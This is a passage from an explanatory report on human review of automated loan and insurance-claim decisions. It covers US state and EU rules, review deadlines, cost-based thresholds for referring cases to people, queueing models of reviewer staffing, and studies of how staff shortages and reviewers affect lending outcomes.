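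For home, car and other property insurance, the nearest equivalent was a Florida bill, HB 527. According to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, it would have covered insurers generally, as well as workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organisations. It would have required a qualified person to decide any denial or reduction of a claim. Davis and Kennedy-Benjamin report that this person would have had to analyse the facts independently and certify that AI was not the sole decision-maker. The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026. It died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026). The Senate's own version died in committee the same day, and a similar bill had failed in 2025.

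Property insurers therefore have to rely mainly on general rules. In December 2023 the NAIC published a model bulletin on AI, which state regulators can adopt as guidance. Most states have adopted it in some form, according to RISE Health. According to Davis and Kennedy-Benjamin, who work for a company that sells claims services, the bulletin's main expectations are that insurers have a written programme for governing their AI, test their data and models for errors and unfair discrimination, and take responsibility for tools they buy from others.

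The bulletin applies to all lines of insurance and includes claims handling, but it doesn't require a person to review denials. It treats the extent of human involvement in the final decision as one factor in how strict an insurer's controls should be. An insurer that lets software refuse claims alone should therefore expect to need stronger controls than one whose staff make the decision. If staff merely sign off on the software's decisions, an insurer that cites their involvement to justify lighter controls has neither meaningful human review nor strong controls.

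The EU's AI Act also leaves most claims decisions out of its high-risk list. The insurance entry in Annex III covers AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and doesn't mention claims handling, property insurance or car insurance. From December 2027, a life insurer that uses software to decide how much to charge someone with diabetes will need the human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems. The entry doesn't cover software that refuses a claim for a stolen bicycle, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still restrict that refusal.

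### Deadlines for a treatment request and a stolen bicycle

Health insurers need a clinician for each denial and have much less time than lenders. For example, when a doctor in Washington electronically requests a knee operation for a patient, the insurer has three calendar days, excluding holidays, to decide and notify the doctor, or one day if the request is urgent. If the doctor sends the request by other means, the insurer has five days, or two if it is urgent.

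A property insurer has longer. If the customer whose bicycle was stolen lives in California, the state's fair claims settlement regulations require her insurer to accept or deny the claim within 40 calendar days of receiving proof of the loss.

| Step | Knee operation (Washington, electronic request) | Stolen bicycle (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial response | Ask for any missing information within 1 calendar day | Acknowledge the claim within 15 calendar days |
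| Decision | 3 calendar days, excluding holidays, or 1 if urgent | 40 calendar days after proof of the claim |
| More time | The insurer may set a reasonable period for the doctor to send missing information | Written notice with reasons, repeated every 30 calendar days |
| Payment | 30 days for a complete claim after the operation | 30 calendar days after accepting the claim |

The payment deadline for the operation comes from a separate Washington act of 2026, summarised by WSHA (2026), the state's hospital association.

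California's limits for health insurers are slightly looser than Washington's. SB 1120, as enacted, allows five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger, and 30 days for a review after treatment. The insurer can exceed the limit for an ordinary or urgent request if it lacks necessary information, needs an expert reviewer or has asked for another examination, but it must tell the doctor and patient why. The law doesn't list a staff shortage as a reason for delay. The state can fine a health plan for each missed deadline.

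### When the clinicians fall behind

A hypothetical health insurer in Washington has the same workload and staff shortage as the lender. Its software sends clinicians 200 electronic requests each working day, and each request takes them 30 minutes. Some clinicians have left, and the rest can decide only 180 requests a day (all figures are invented).

The backlog grows by 20 cases a day, as it did at the lender, but cases miss their deadlines much sooner. These estimates are for clinicians who take the oldest cases first and don't work at weekends. An ordinary request sent on a Friday is due on Monday, so Friday's requests start to run late after about nine working days, when the backlog reaches 180 cases, or one day's work. After 27 working days, the backlog is 540 cases, a new request waits three working days, and nearly every new request from then on misses its deadline. The lender took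 about nine months to reach that point.

Unlike the lender, the health insurer can't shorten the queue by letting software refuse more requests, at least on grounds of medical necessity. It can hire more reviewers, approve more requests, take longer to decide or spend less time on each case.

A duty to review only denials pushes insurers towards approving cheap treatments automatically. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer loosens its escalation threshold so that the software approves another 20 requests a day, five of which clinicians would have refused. Reviewing all 20 would take ten hours and cost $1,500 at $150 an hour. If the five treatments cost $200 each, approving them costs $1,000, less than the review. If they cost $2,000 each, approving them costs $10,000, and the insurer would do better to hire clinicians. Many patients will be glad of the automatic approvals, but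 the pressure to approve is weaker for expensive treatments, where a denial matters most to both sides.

Denials can also take more of the clinicians' time than approvals. In Iowa, each denial requires a signed statement and may lead to a consultation, then an appeal before a different reviewer. Iowa's rules are stricter for audits, in which an insurer investigates a claim or asks for more documents. From 2027, an insurer must complete an audit within 45 days of receiving the documents it requested. If the state's insurance commissioner finds after a hearing that an insurer has broken the audit rules, the insurer must approve the claim and pay it with 10% annual interest.

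California prohibits software from delaying care on medical grounds, and Washington and Iowa prohibit AI from being the only means or basis of a delay. An insurer can't avoid these rules by having its software leave difficult requests untouched. From 2027, Iowa also requires a qualified reviewer for any "downgrade", which includes changing an urgent request to an ordinary one.

An insurer is more likely to gain time by asking for more documents, because the time limit in Washington and California starts when the insurer has the information it needs. California allows it to ask only for what is reasonably necessary. A sudden rise in document requests when the queue is long would suggest that the insurer is using them to delay decisions.

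**Spending less time.** If the clinicians cut each review from 30 minutes to 27, they could decide all 200 cases a day, possibly with no harm to anyone. If the insurer had lost half of its original clinicians, the rest would have only 15 minutes for each case. At some point, the reviews would become nominal. In Arizona, that would plainly break the rule against relying solely on another source, and in California and Washington it would break the duty to consider the patient's history. But the acts don't set a minimum review time. Nominal review is also harder to notice than missed deadlines or extra payments, which show up in the insurer's records straight away, because the queue appears to be under control.

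A backlog would affect the stolen bicycle claim differently. The California insurer could write to the customer every 30 days to explain why it needs more time. It could also let its software refuse more theft claims, because SB 1120 doesn't apply to property insurance. The insurer would have to give its reasons in writing, but it may be that no person has checked them before the customer receives them.

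## Setting the threshold for sending a case to a person

The Californian insurer may choose which theft claims its staff check, and US lenders have much the same freedom over loan applications. A firm with this freedom can set its escalation threshold by cost, so that a person reviews a case when the review would reduce the expected loss by more than the review costs. Expected loss is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $500.

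### The reject option and learning to defer

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item, which engineers call the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule in terms of cost. If a mistake costs 1 and a referral costs a fixed amount c, the software should decide only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. For example, if a referral costs a fifth as much as a mistake, that chance must be at least 80%. With two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a referral that costs more than half as much as a mistake is never worthwhile.

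A fixed cost per referral does not account for how good the reviewer is at each kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, showed that the reject option amounts to assuming that the reviewer does equally well on every case. In their example, melanoma-detection software often misses tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would refer those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting such tumours, the software should decide.

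An alternative, learning to defer, trains the software to allow for the reviewer's likely errors. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that under this approach the software should refer a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the software to be right. A firm can also count the cost of the reviewer's time against referral. The reviewer may have information that the software lacks, such as what an applicant says on the phone.

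Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated reviewers. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) assigned fraud alerts to software or to teams of nine simulated analysts, each with a limited workload. Their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But the researchers chose the formula that determined the analysts' errors, so a real claims team might gain more or less.

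Alves and colleagues warn that some learning-to-defer methods train the software to concentrate on the cases it will keep and don't penalise its mistakes on those it will refer. The software is then weakest on the cases that a firm would hand back to it when reviewers are scarce. For this reason, the researchers train their own software on all cases. A lender that buys scoring software should find out which method the supplier used before it considers referring fewer cases to reviewers during a backlog.

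### The lender's review band

The invented lender earns $600 on average from a repaid loan and loses $5,400 on a default (all its figures in this section are invented). Let p be the probability that an applicant will default. Approving the loan brings an expected gain of 600(1 − p) and an expected loss of 5,400p, which are equal when p is 10%. Without reviewers, the software should approve applicants below 10% and decline those above.

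Some loss remains even then. Each approval carries an expected loss of 5,400p from default, and each refusal gives up an expected profit of 600(1 − p). The software chooses the cheaper of the two errors, so the loss that a perfect reviewer could still remove is:

avoidable loss = the smaller of 5,400p and 600(1 − p)

Lykouris and Weng measure the loss from leaving a social media post unreviewed in the same way.

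Real reviewers remove only part of the avoidable loss. Suppose the lender's reviewers remove a tenth of it, and each review takes 30 minutes at $90 an hour, or $45. A review then pays for itself when the avoidable loss exceeds $450. Among applicants the software would approve, 5,400p reaches $450 when p is 8.3%. Among those it would decline, 600(1 − p) falls to $450 when p is 25%. The review band therefore runs from 8.3% to 25%, or from a score of 70 down to 50 on this lender's scale.

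| Default probability (all figures invented) | Software's decision without review | Avoidable loss | Loss removed by review | Gain after paying $45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Approve | $270 | $27.00 | −$18.00 |
| 8.3% | Approve | $450 | $45.00 | $0 |
| 10% | Either | $540 | $54.00 | $9.00 |
| 14% | Decline | $516 | $51.60 | $6.60 |
| 25% | Decline | $450 | $45.00 | $0 |
| 40% | Decline | $360 | $36.00 | −$9.00 |

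The band extends less than 2 percentage points below the 10% line and 15 points above it. A default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, so the avoidable loss climbs steeply as the probability of default rises to 10%, then falls slowly. A lender that centred its band on the line, from 5% to 15%, would spend $45 each on reviews of safe applicants, which is more than those reviews are worth. It would also automatically decline applicants between 15% and 25% whose cases are worth reviewing.

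### How little it takes to change the answer

A review costs $45 and, at the best point in the band, gains the lender $9 after that cost. The 160 band reviews each day cost $7,200 and produce a net gain of less than $1,440. If reviewers remove 8% of the avoidable loss instead of 10%, a review saves at most $43.20, which is less than it costs.

| Share of avoidable loss that reviewers remove (invented) | Review band | Largest gain per review |
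|---|---|---|
| 8% | None | −$1.80 |
| 9% | 9.3% to 16.7% | $3.60 |
| 10% | 8.3% to 25% | $9.00 |
| 12% | 6.9% to 37.5% | $19.80 |
| 15% | 5.6% to 50% | $36.00 |

A few defaults can account for the difference between these rows. The applicant who scored 61 has a default probability of 14%. Of 100 applicants like him, 86 would repay, so the lender gives up $51,600 if the software declines them all. Suppose reviewers approve 19 of the 100 and one of the 19 defaults. The lender gains $5,400, which is about a tenth of the $51,600 and $900 more than the reviews cost. If two default, the lender loses $600 before paying for the reviews. One default more or less could easily be chance in a group this small, so the lender needs results from many more cases to know whether its reviewers are worth their cost.

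The range of scores worth reviewing also depends on the size of the loan. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) derives a separate threshold for each bank transfer that software checks for fraud, because the cost of a mistake varies between transfers. Suppose the lender's profits and losses rise in proportion to the loan, while a review still costs $45 and removes a tenth of the avoidable loss. For a loan twice the average size, the band widens to between 4.2% and 62.5%. For a loan half the average size, the avoidable loss never exceeds $270, so review never pays. The lender therefore has a reason to review large requests more often. It now reviews every request above $25,000 regardless of score, which this reasoning doesn't support, because a large loan to someone almost certain to repay may not be worth a reviewer's time.

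### Which claims are worth checking

Suppose an insurer's software pays every claim that no person reviews, and a review costs $60 and catches 60% of invalid claims (invented figures). A review is worth its cost when the probability that the claim is invalid, multiplied by its amount, exceeds $100, because 60% of $100 is $60. The threshold is therefore 5% for a $2,000 claim and 20% for a $500 claim. A claim under $100 isn't worth reviewing even if it is certainly invalid. If the insurer uses the same probability threshold for claims of every size, it will review too many small claims and too few large ones.

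Most claims under review will be valid, and each of those customers has to wait. *The Impact of Auditing Strategies on Insurers’ Profitability* accounts for customers by requiring that the insurance contract remain attractive to them. A simpler method is to assign a dollar cost to the delay. If each valid claim sent to review costs $20 in complaints, lost business and customer inconvenience (another invented figure), the threshold rises from 5% to 6.6% for a $2,000 claim and from 20% to 25% for a $500 claim. The effect is larger for small claims because the $20 is a larger share of the possible saving.

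Deterrence is a reason to review more claims. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, studied theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer, where the average claim cost €1,284 and an investigation €280. If investigators always discovered the truth, investigating an average claim would pay for itself when the probability of fraud exceeded about 22%. Dionne and colleagues argue that the insurer should also investigate some claims below that level, because the risk of investigation discourages fraud. They conclude that an insurer should not run its fraud unit as a profit centre, since the unit would then have reason to drop those investigations.

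Before counting any deterrence, the model recommended investigating 9.2% of claims. Those investigations would cover 67% of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the honest ones, and 57.8% of them would find fraud. The model predicted a saving of €21 million, compared with €51 million in fraudulent claims. These figures come from a calculation rather than a trial, and they assume that every investigation reaches the right answer.

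The 57.8% is an average, so it doesn't contradict the 22% threshold. Whether to investigate one more claim depends on the least suspicious claims the insurer already investigates. A fraud unit with a high success rate may be ignoring moderately suspicious claims that would also repay the cost.

### Probabilities that are wrong

The cost rule only works if the software is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match what happens. For example, of the applicants to whom it gives a 10% chance of default, about one in ten should default. Software can rank applicants correctly and still be badly calibrated.

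Suppose the lender's software gives a group of applicants an 8% chance of default, but after a rise in unemployment the true figure is 12%. Because 8% is below the review band, the software approves them without review. The lender expects to earn an average of $120 per loan but instead loses an average of $120.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best balance between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A lender could apply this idea by adjusting its approval and decline cut-offs separately, using the outcomes it observes near each one. The experiments used remote-sensing images, so they don't show how much a lender would gain.

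The lender has much better evidence for checking its predictions near the approval cut-off than near the decline cut-off. Near 8.3%, it can compare predictions with the repayment records of loans that the software approved. Near 25%, it has repayment records only for applicants whom reviewers approved, presumably the most promising ones. The software declines everyone above 25%, so the lender can hardly check the probability it used to set the decline cut-off.

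Insurers have a similar problem with claims they pay without investigation, because an undetected fraud looks like an honest claim. Dionne and colleagues arranged for about 1,000 claims that the insurer considered clean to be re-examined, and 55 of them contained some indication of fraud. An indication isn't proof, but the insurer would have missed these claims without this kind of below-threshold testing.

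Software that learns from reviewers' decisions can make the problem worse. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that either answer a question or refer it to an expert. The system gets feedback on an answer only when an expert checks it. A few early successes at a certain confidence level can therefore make the system seem reliable at that level, and it then stops referring the cases that would reveal its mistakes.

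Their remedy is to assume the lowest plausible accuracy until experts have checked enough answers. A lender that installs new scoring software could likewise start with a wide band and narrow it as results come in. Saketos and colleagues also count the delay to later cases against each referral, so the threshold depends on the length of the queue.

### Unfamiliar cases

A band based on scores catches ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two. A case is ambiguous when the available data fit more than one outcome, as when two applicants have identical files but only one repays. A case is novel when it differs greatly from the software's training data. The software may then give it a confident score that has little basis.

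Novel cases become more common when customers or the economy change after the training data were collected, which is known as drift. A new type of employment contract might cause this. A firm can use a separate filter that compares each case with the training data and sends unusual ones to a person before the software scores them. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any scoring software but can't use information from that software about its mistakes. The filter therefore works best alongside the review band.

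Neither method would reliably help the near-retiree with the severance payment, because the software would not distinguish him from any other applicant with no income. The lender would need to add a question about severance payments or give him an easy way to reach a person.

### Losses that fall on the customer

The lender's $600 is the profit it loses when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It doesn't include the applicant's loss, such as a higher interest rate elsewhere or a car repair he can't afford. If the lender added $300 for this (an invented figure), a wrongful refusal would cost $900. The software's own approval line would move from 10% to 14.3%, and the review band would run from 8.3% to 50%. A default can also leave the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record, so the lender should add something to the $5,400 as well.

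An insurer's accounts show wrongly refused claims as savings unless customers successfully dispute the refusals. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of valid $2,000 claims, valid claimants sent to review lose an average of $20 each, as much as the hypothetical cost of delay. An insurer that counts every refusal as an invalid claim caught will therefore overestimate the benefit of review and send too many claims to reviewers.

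A pure cost rule also gives the least human attention to people who borrow small amounts. The lender would never review a loan of half the average size, even though a $3,000 loan may matter more to a low-income applicant than a $30,000 loan does to a wealthier one. The firm can correct this by including the customer's losses in the calculation, or by sending some cases to human reviewers regardless of cost.

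### How lenders and insurers set thresholds in practice

Firms tend to describe their thresholds without giving a calculation. The German banks' risk threshold of about €1 million may be sensible, but such a round figure looks more like a convention than the result of a cost calculation.

*Strategies for detecting fraudulent claims in the automobile insurance industry* (Viaene, Ayuso and colleagues, 2007) gives the fullest description of insurers' practice. It reported that firms often designed their fraud scores to minimise the number of errors rather than their cost. Few insurers systematically tracked what their investigations cost. Many relied on individual claims handlers to notice warning signs, although the handlers had little time and no natural incentive to look for them. Insurers have automated much more since then, so these findings may no longer hold.

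Viaene and colleagues also showed why an insurer needs to know more than the average cost of an investigation. They examined 2,403 car damage claims that a Spanish insurer had investigated. Investigations cost €72 on average, but €232 for fraudulent claims and €60 for honest ones. An insurer that assumed €72 for every case would underestimate the cost of catching fraud.

An accounting mistake can flood a review queue. One attempt to set a threshold by cost sent 82% of honest claims to investigation when it used average costs. The calculation counted the saving from catching fraud twice, because it charged the insurer for each fraudulent claim paid and also credited the same amount for each one caught. This made investigation seem worthwhile at too low a probability of fraud. The calculation also left out the cost of delays to honest customers, which would have raised the threshold.

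The budget often determines how many cases people review. Dionne and colleagues account for this by adding a spending limit to their model. The insurer still investigates the most suspicious claims first, taking each customer's characteristics into account, but it may have to stop before it reaches all the claims that would repay the cost of investigation.

The cost rule can then be used to calculate the cost of a limit on reviews. If the hypothetical lender could review only 100 of the 160 cases in its band each day, it should drop those near 8.3% and 25%, where review gains it almost nothing. Counting only the lender's own losses, dropping 60 reviews would cost less than $540 a day. If the lender also counts the applicant's $300 loss from a wrongful refusal, each case it drops near 25% costs $22.50.

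## Working out how many reviewers the threshold requires

The invented lender gains almost nothing from reviewing cases at the edges of its band. Suppose it narrows the band slightly, so that 152 of its 1,000 daily applications fall inside instead of 160, and leaves the 40 cases referred for other reasons to a separate team. It now has to work out how many reviewers those 152 cases need. (All the lender's figures in this section are invented.)

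A reviewer takes 30 minutes to read a file and decide the case. Making phone calls, requesting documents and writing down the reasons add 15 minutes on average, so a case takes 45 minutes in all. A reviewer is paid for eight hours and spends two of them on breaks, meetings and training. The remaining six hours are enough for eight cases.

The day's 152 cases therefore need 114 hours of work, which would fully occupy 19 reviewers. The lender has 20, so its reviewer capacity is 160 cases a day and its utilisation is 95%. A manager who counted only the 30 minutes and assumed an eight-hour day would conclude that ten reviewers were enough.

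The earlier cost of $45 per review still holds if the $90 rate for an hour of reviewing also covers the rest of the reviewer's paid day. At eight cases a day, one reviewer then costs the lender $360 a day.

### Little's law

John Little, an American operations researcher, proved in 1961 that three averages in any stable queue are tied together:

L = λW

L is the average number of cases in the queue, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per day, and W is the average number of days a case spends in the queue. If the lender has 304 undecided cases on an average day and 152 arrive daily, a case spends an average of two days in the queue.

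The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of review, so it is a useful check on a firm's own reports. If a lender has 304 undecided cases and claims to decide them within a day, one of its figures is wrong. But the law describes long-run averages, so a lender can't use it to predict the wait while a queue is still growing. Nor can the lender use it to work out how long the queue will be with a given number of staff.

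### The Erlang C formula

Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen telephone company, published a formula in 1917 for the chance that a caller, or here a case, has to wait because everyone is busy. Its inputs are the number of reviewers, N, and the workload, a, which is the number of reviewers the arriving cases would keep fully occupied. For the lender, N is 20 and a is 19.

all busy = (aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − a)

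someone free = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

chance of waiting = all busy / (all busy + someone free)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The first line gives the relative weight of all the situations in which every reviewer has a case, and the second does the same for those in which at least one reviewer is free. The mean wait then depends on spare capacity:

mean wait = chance of waiting / (reviewer capacity − cases arriving)

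With 20 reviewers, a case has about a 75% chance of having to wait. Dividing that probability by the spare capacity of eight reviews a day gives a mean wait of 0.094 days, or about half an hour in a six-hour working day. On average, 14 cases are waiting and reviewers are working on another 19.

So three cases in four have to wait, but hardly any wait long, because with 20 people sharing one queue, somebody finishes a case every two or three minutes. Under the same model, the chance of waiting more than a full day is about 1 in 4,000. If the lender's cases regularly wait three days, then for some time either more cases have probably been arriving than planned or reviewers have been deciding fewer than planned, since chance alone would rarely cause such long waits.

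### A busy month

Suppose applications rise by 25% for 20 working days, perhaps because a competitor has stopped lending. The lender now receives 1,250 a day, and 190 fall in the review band. Reviewers can decide 160 a day, so the backlog grows by 30 cases a day and reaches 600 by the end of that period. A new case then waits nearly four working days. That is well inside the 30-day US limit, so managers would see no missed deadlines to warn them of the backlog.

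When applications return to normal, the lender has eight spare reviews a day. Clearing 600 cases takes 75 working days, almost four times as long as the surge lasted. Nearly 80% of the total waiting happens after the surge has ended, when someone looking at the day's arrivals may no longer see the cause.

| Reviewers (all figures invented) | Utilisation in a normal month | Mean wait in a normal month | Backlog after the surge | Working days to clear it |
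|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100% | Grows without limit | 760 | Never clears |
| 20 | 95% | 34 minutes | 600 | 75 |
| 21 | 90% | 13 minutes | 440 | 28 |
| 22 | 86% | 6 minutes | 280 | 12 |

Adding two reviewers would cost $720 a day and shorten the recovery after a surge from 75 days to 12. In a normal month, they would save the average applicant less than half an hour, and that saving alone hardly seems worth the cost.

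The lender still has a reason not to hire them. The $45 cost per review assumes that every reviewer is fully occupied. At 95% utilisation, the lender pays for 160 reviews and gets 152, so each costs about $47. With 22 reviewers, the spare capacity raises the cost to $52. Even the most useful reviews in the band save only $54, so the lender would gain at most about $2 from each. A lender that ignores the cost of spare capacity when it sets its threshold will send more cases to human review than it is willing to hire reviewers for.

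### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any reviewer can take any case, and that no applicant withdraws while waiting. It also assumes that all 20 reviewers are at work. If each is away for 10% of working days on holiday or sick leave, only 18 are present on an average day, and they can decide 144 cases, fewer than the 152 that arrive. The lender needs to employ 23 reviewers to have at least 20 at work on an average day.

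Returned files can have the same effect. Suppose one file in five comes back with new documents and takes another 15 minutes. That adds the equivalent of ten full reviews a day and raises utilisation from 95% to 101%. The lender wouldn't see this increase in its count of new cases.

Bunched arrivals do less harm than either of these. If 232 cases arrive on Mondays, after the weekend, and 132 on each other day, the weekly total is unchanged. Reviewers end Monday with 72 cases undecided and clear them by Thursday, so some cases are delayed each week but no lasting backlog builds up.

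Specialist work is a bigger problem because it splits the team. If two reviewers handled only self-employed applicants, also at 95% utilisation, cases would wait more than a day on average. If the lender gave each of its 20 reviewers a separate queue, the mean wait would be over two days, even with the same number of cases. A case could then be stuck behind a difficult file while another reviewer had nothing to do. Some cases need a specialist, but the lender should expect to keep more spare capacity in small teams.

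When applicants give up waiting, the queue becomes shorter than the formula predicts, which can look like good management. The first to leave are probably those with other offers, who may also be the safest borrowers.

The assumption of independent arrivals does not hold for insurers after a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer's handlers can decide 110 claims a day and normally receive 100. A storm brings 3,000 extra claims within a few days. With ten spare decisions a day, the handlers need 300 working days to clear the backlog. If they take the oldest claims first, a customer whose bicycle is stolen the following week waits 27 working days. If each storm claim takes twice as long as an ordinary one because somebody has to inspect the house, that wait doubles and would breach California's 40-day limit unless the insurer wrote to explain the delay.

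An insurer would not employ enough claims handlers all year to cover the week after a storm, so it has to find extra people quickly. Its competitors in the same area will be looking for them too.

### What mortgage lenders did when they ran short of staff

US mortgage lenders had this problem nationwide in 2020, when interest rates fell and millions of homeowners applied to refinance (replace their mortgage with a cheaper one). A person works on nearly every mortgage, whereas the invented lender's reviewers see 15% of applications. The evidence is therefore a better guide to what firms do under pressure than to how large the effects would be elsewhere.

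*How Resilient Is Mortgage Credit Supply?* (Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues, 2021) combined industry staffing surveys with records of almost all US mortgage applications. Lenders made 5.3 loans a month per sales employee in the first quarter of 2020 and more than eight by the second half of the year. In the third quarter, they advertised over 2.5 times as many loan officer jobs as a year earlier. But loan officers need a licence, and half of the places that took applicants' fingerprints had closed early in the pandemic. From March to October, the industry gained 11,200 fewer new licences than it would have on earlier trends, a shortfall of about a quarter.

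After adjusting for differences between borrowers, loans and counties, Fuster and colleagues found that processing took 11 to 13 days longer at the peak, on top of an average of about 48 days. Staff shortages probably don't explain all of the delay, since closed offices also made it harder to verify people's jobs and register property. The pressure was also greatest on sales staff, while the workload of other employees rose about as much as it had in earlier booms.

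Lenders charged more, too. In the last three quarters of 2020 they earned $171 billion from making and selling mortgages, about twice what they would have earned at their previous margin. High demand usually raises margins, but its usual effect accounted for less than half of the increase. Fuster and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the difficulty of expanding capacity. In *Queuing, Service Time, and Price Dynamics in Residential Mortgage Lending* (2026), Horvath and Kay call the evidence that capacity limits raise margins circumstantial. It relies on tight capacity and high margins occurring at the same time.

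A lender that automates 80% of its decisions can still fall behind on the other 20%. By 2020, 91% of lenders took applications online, but more software at the start of the process didn't remove the bottleneck. In slides from 2025, Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues compare technology-based lenders with other nonbank lenders. Before the pandemic, the technology-based lenders were about seven days faster on similar loans. They then slowed by about 11 days, compared with nine for the others. The technology-based lenders remained faster, but their share of comparable loans didn't grow.

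### Who waits when there are too few staff

The queueing examples above assume that reviewers take the oldest case first. Loan officers with a backlog have a reason to start with the easy files, and several studies suggest that they do. Sharpe and Sherlund (2016), in *Crowding Out Effects of Refinancing on New Purchase Mortgages*, found that lenders short of processing capacity made fewer loans to people with low or modest credit scores.

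Choi, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Clogged Intermediation*, tested whether refinancing crowds out home buyers. Refinancing is usually quicker to process, partly because the lender may already know the borrower and can often skip a detailed appraisal. Using US bank data from 2004 to 2013, they measured how busy a bank was by dividing its undecided applications at the end of each quarter by the number it received that quarter. They compared each bank's busy and less busy counties within the same metropolitan area. After 2008, banks made 6 percentage points more refinance loans and 4 points fewer home purchase loans in their busy counties.

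A bank-wide shortage of capital can't easily explain a difference between two counties served by the same bank. Local demand might explain part of it, because a county where many owners want to refinance will also have busier loan officers.

*Mortgage Seasonality, Capacity Constraints, and Lender Responses* (Jo and Liu, 2024) uses the home-buying season as a cleaner test of how workload affects refusals. Home-purchase applications run 15% to 18% above average from March to June, while mortgage staffing stays roughly flat all year. Refinancing has no such season, so refinance applicants in June should be much like those in December. Yet for each 10% seasonal rise in purchase applications, the refusal rate for refinancing rose by 0.47 percentage points, from an average of about 17%. Lenders that mainly did refinancing showed no such pattern, which supports the explanation that the others refused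 more applicants because they were short of staff.

Jo and Liu also found that the extra refusals fell more heavily on Black and Hispanic applicants. Loans made in the busy months were more likely to default, so the lenders were refusing more people without choosing better borrowers. The invented lender has 5% spare capacity, so a 15% rise each spring would create a backlog every year.

The effect on people who never enter the queue is the hardest to see. Frazier and Goodstein (2025), in *Supply Constraints and Failure to Refinance*, followed about 260,000 mortgages whose borrowers would have saved money by refinancing and were likely to qualify. They measured congestion in each state as the number of borrowers with a strong reason to refinance per active loan officer. In a typical busy state, that number rose from 13 in early 2018 to 54 in the second quarter of 2020.

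Congestion made little difference to most owners. Among the tenth with the smallest loan balances, who earn lenders the least, it cut the estimated chance of refinancing in a given quarter from 6.4% to 2.9%. Demand surges at the same time as congestion, so their effects are hard to separate. The estimated effect of congestion was somewhat smaller when the researchers compared states only within the same quarter.

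They estimate that over the whole boom, 7.6% of this group and 4.5% of owners with the next smallest balances missed out on refinancing because lenders were short of capacity. Their headline figure of 12% appears to add these two percentages. The share for both groups combined must lie between them, at around 6%.

Frazier and Goodstein found that fewer of these owners reached the credit check that precedes a price quote, but found no sign that lenders charged them relatively more. Those who did apply for the smallest loans waited nearly four days longer in congested markets, and lenders were slightly more likely to close their applications as incomplete. But most of the effect came before owners applied, so a lender that judges its staffing by the length of its review queue would have no record of the owners who never applied.

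## Checking that reviewers improve decisions, and what workload does to them

The invented lender's review band assumes that reviewers remove a tenth of the avoidable loss, and at 8% no review would be worth its cost. The lender should therefore find out how much its reviewers add, and whether they add less when the queue is long. (All the lender's figures in this section are invented.)

### What reviewers added in studies of lending

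LendingClub ran a large US website where investors funded personal loans. Its software recommended an interest rate for each loan, and staff verified some borrowers. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) treat that verification as randomly assigned, because the company picked some borrowers at random even when they needed no further review. Using data from 2007 to 2020, they compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher rates, and the reviewers' adjustments helped predict default even after accounting for the software's recommended rate.

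A higher rate could itself cause defaults by making a loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate the two explanations. They concluded that the adjustments mostly reflected risk that reviewers had noticed and the software had missed. They also think some increases were precautionary, so some good borrowers probably paid more only because a person had looked at their file.

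The study covers only pricing, so it can't show whether reviewers would have refused the right people. The random assignment is also imperfect if LendingClub verified other borrowers because something looked wrong, since matching borrowers by credit profile wouldn't remove that difference. Verification could involve pay stubs, tax returns or bank statements, according to *FedIncome* (2026), which uses LendingClub's public loan records. Woo and colleagues argue that reviewers read the same information differently from the software, but reviewers may instead have had information the software lacked, such as a pay stub.

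Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All used a platform that scores customers and recommends a credit limit for each. The researchers gave half the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. Customers of the companies with the slider later paid better and had better credit scores.

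The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no measurable difference. When several suppliers competed for a customer, the companies with the slider took on worse risks but won more sales. The control group could still depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers often know their customers, whereas a reviewer of personal loans has usually never met the applicant.

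A Chinese small-business lender uses a process closer to the invented lender's. Its software recommends whether to approve each loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers added profit equal to 0.209% of the amount lent, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

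Even the small average gain may overstate how well the officers judged borrowers. They approved 27% more credit than the software recommended and earned 9% more profit, so some of the gain may come from lending more. The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the smaller loans the software recommended.

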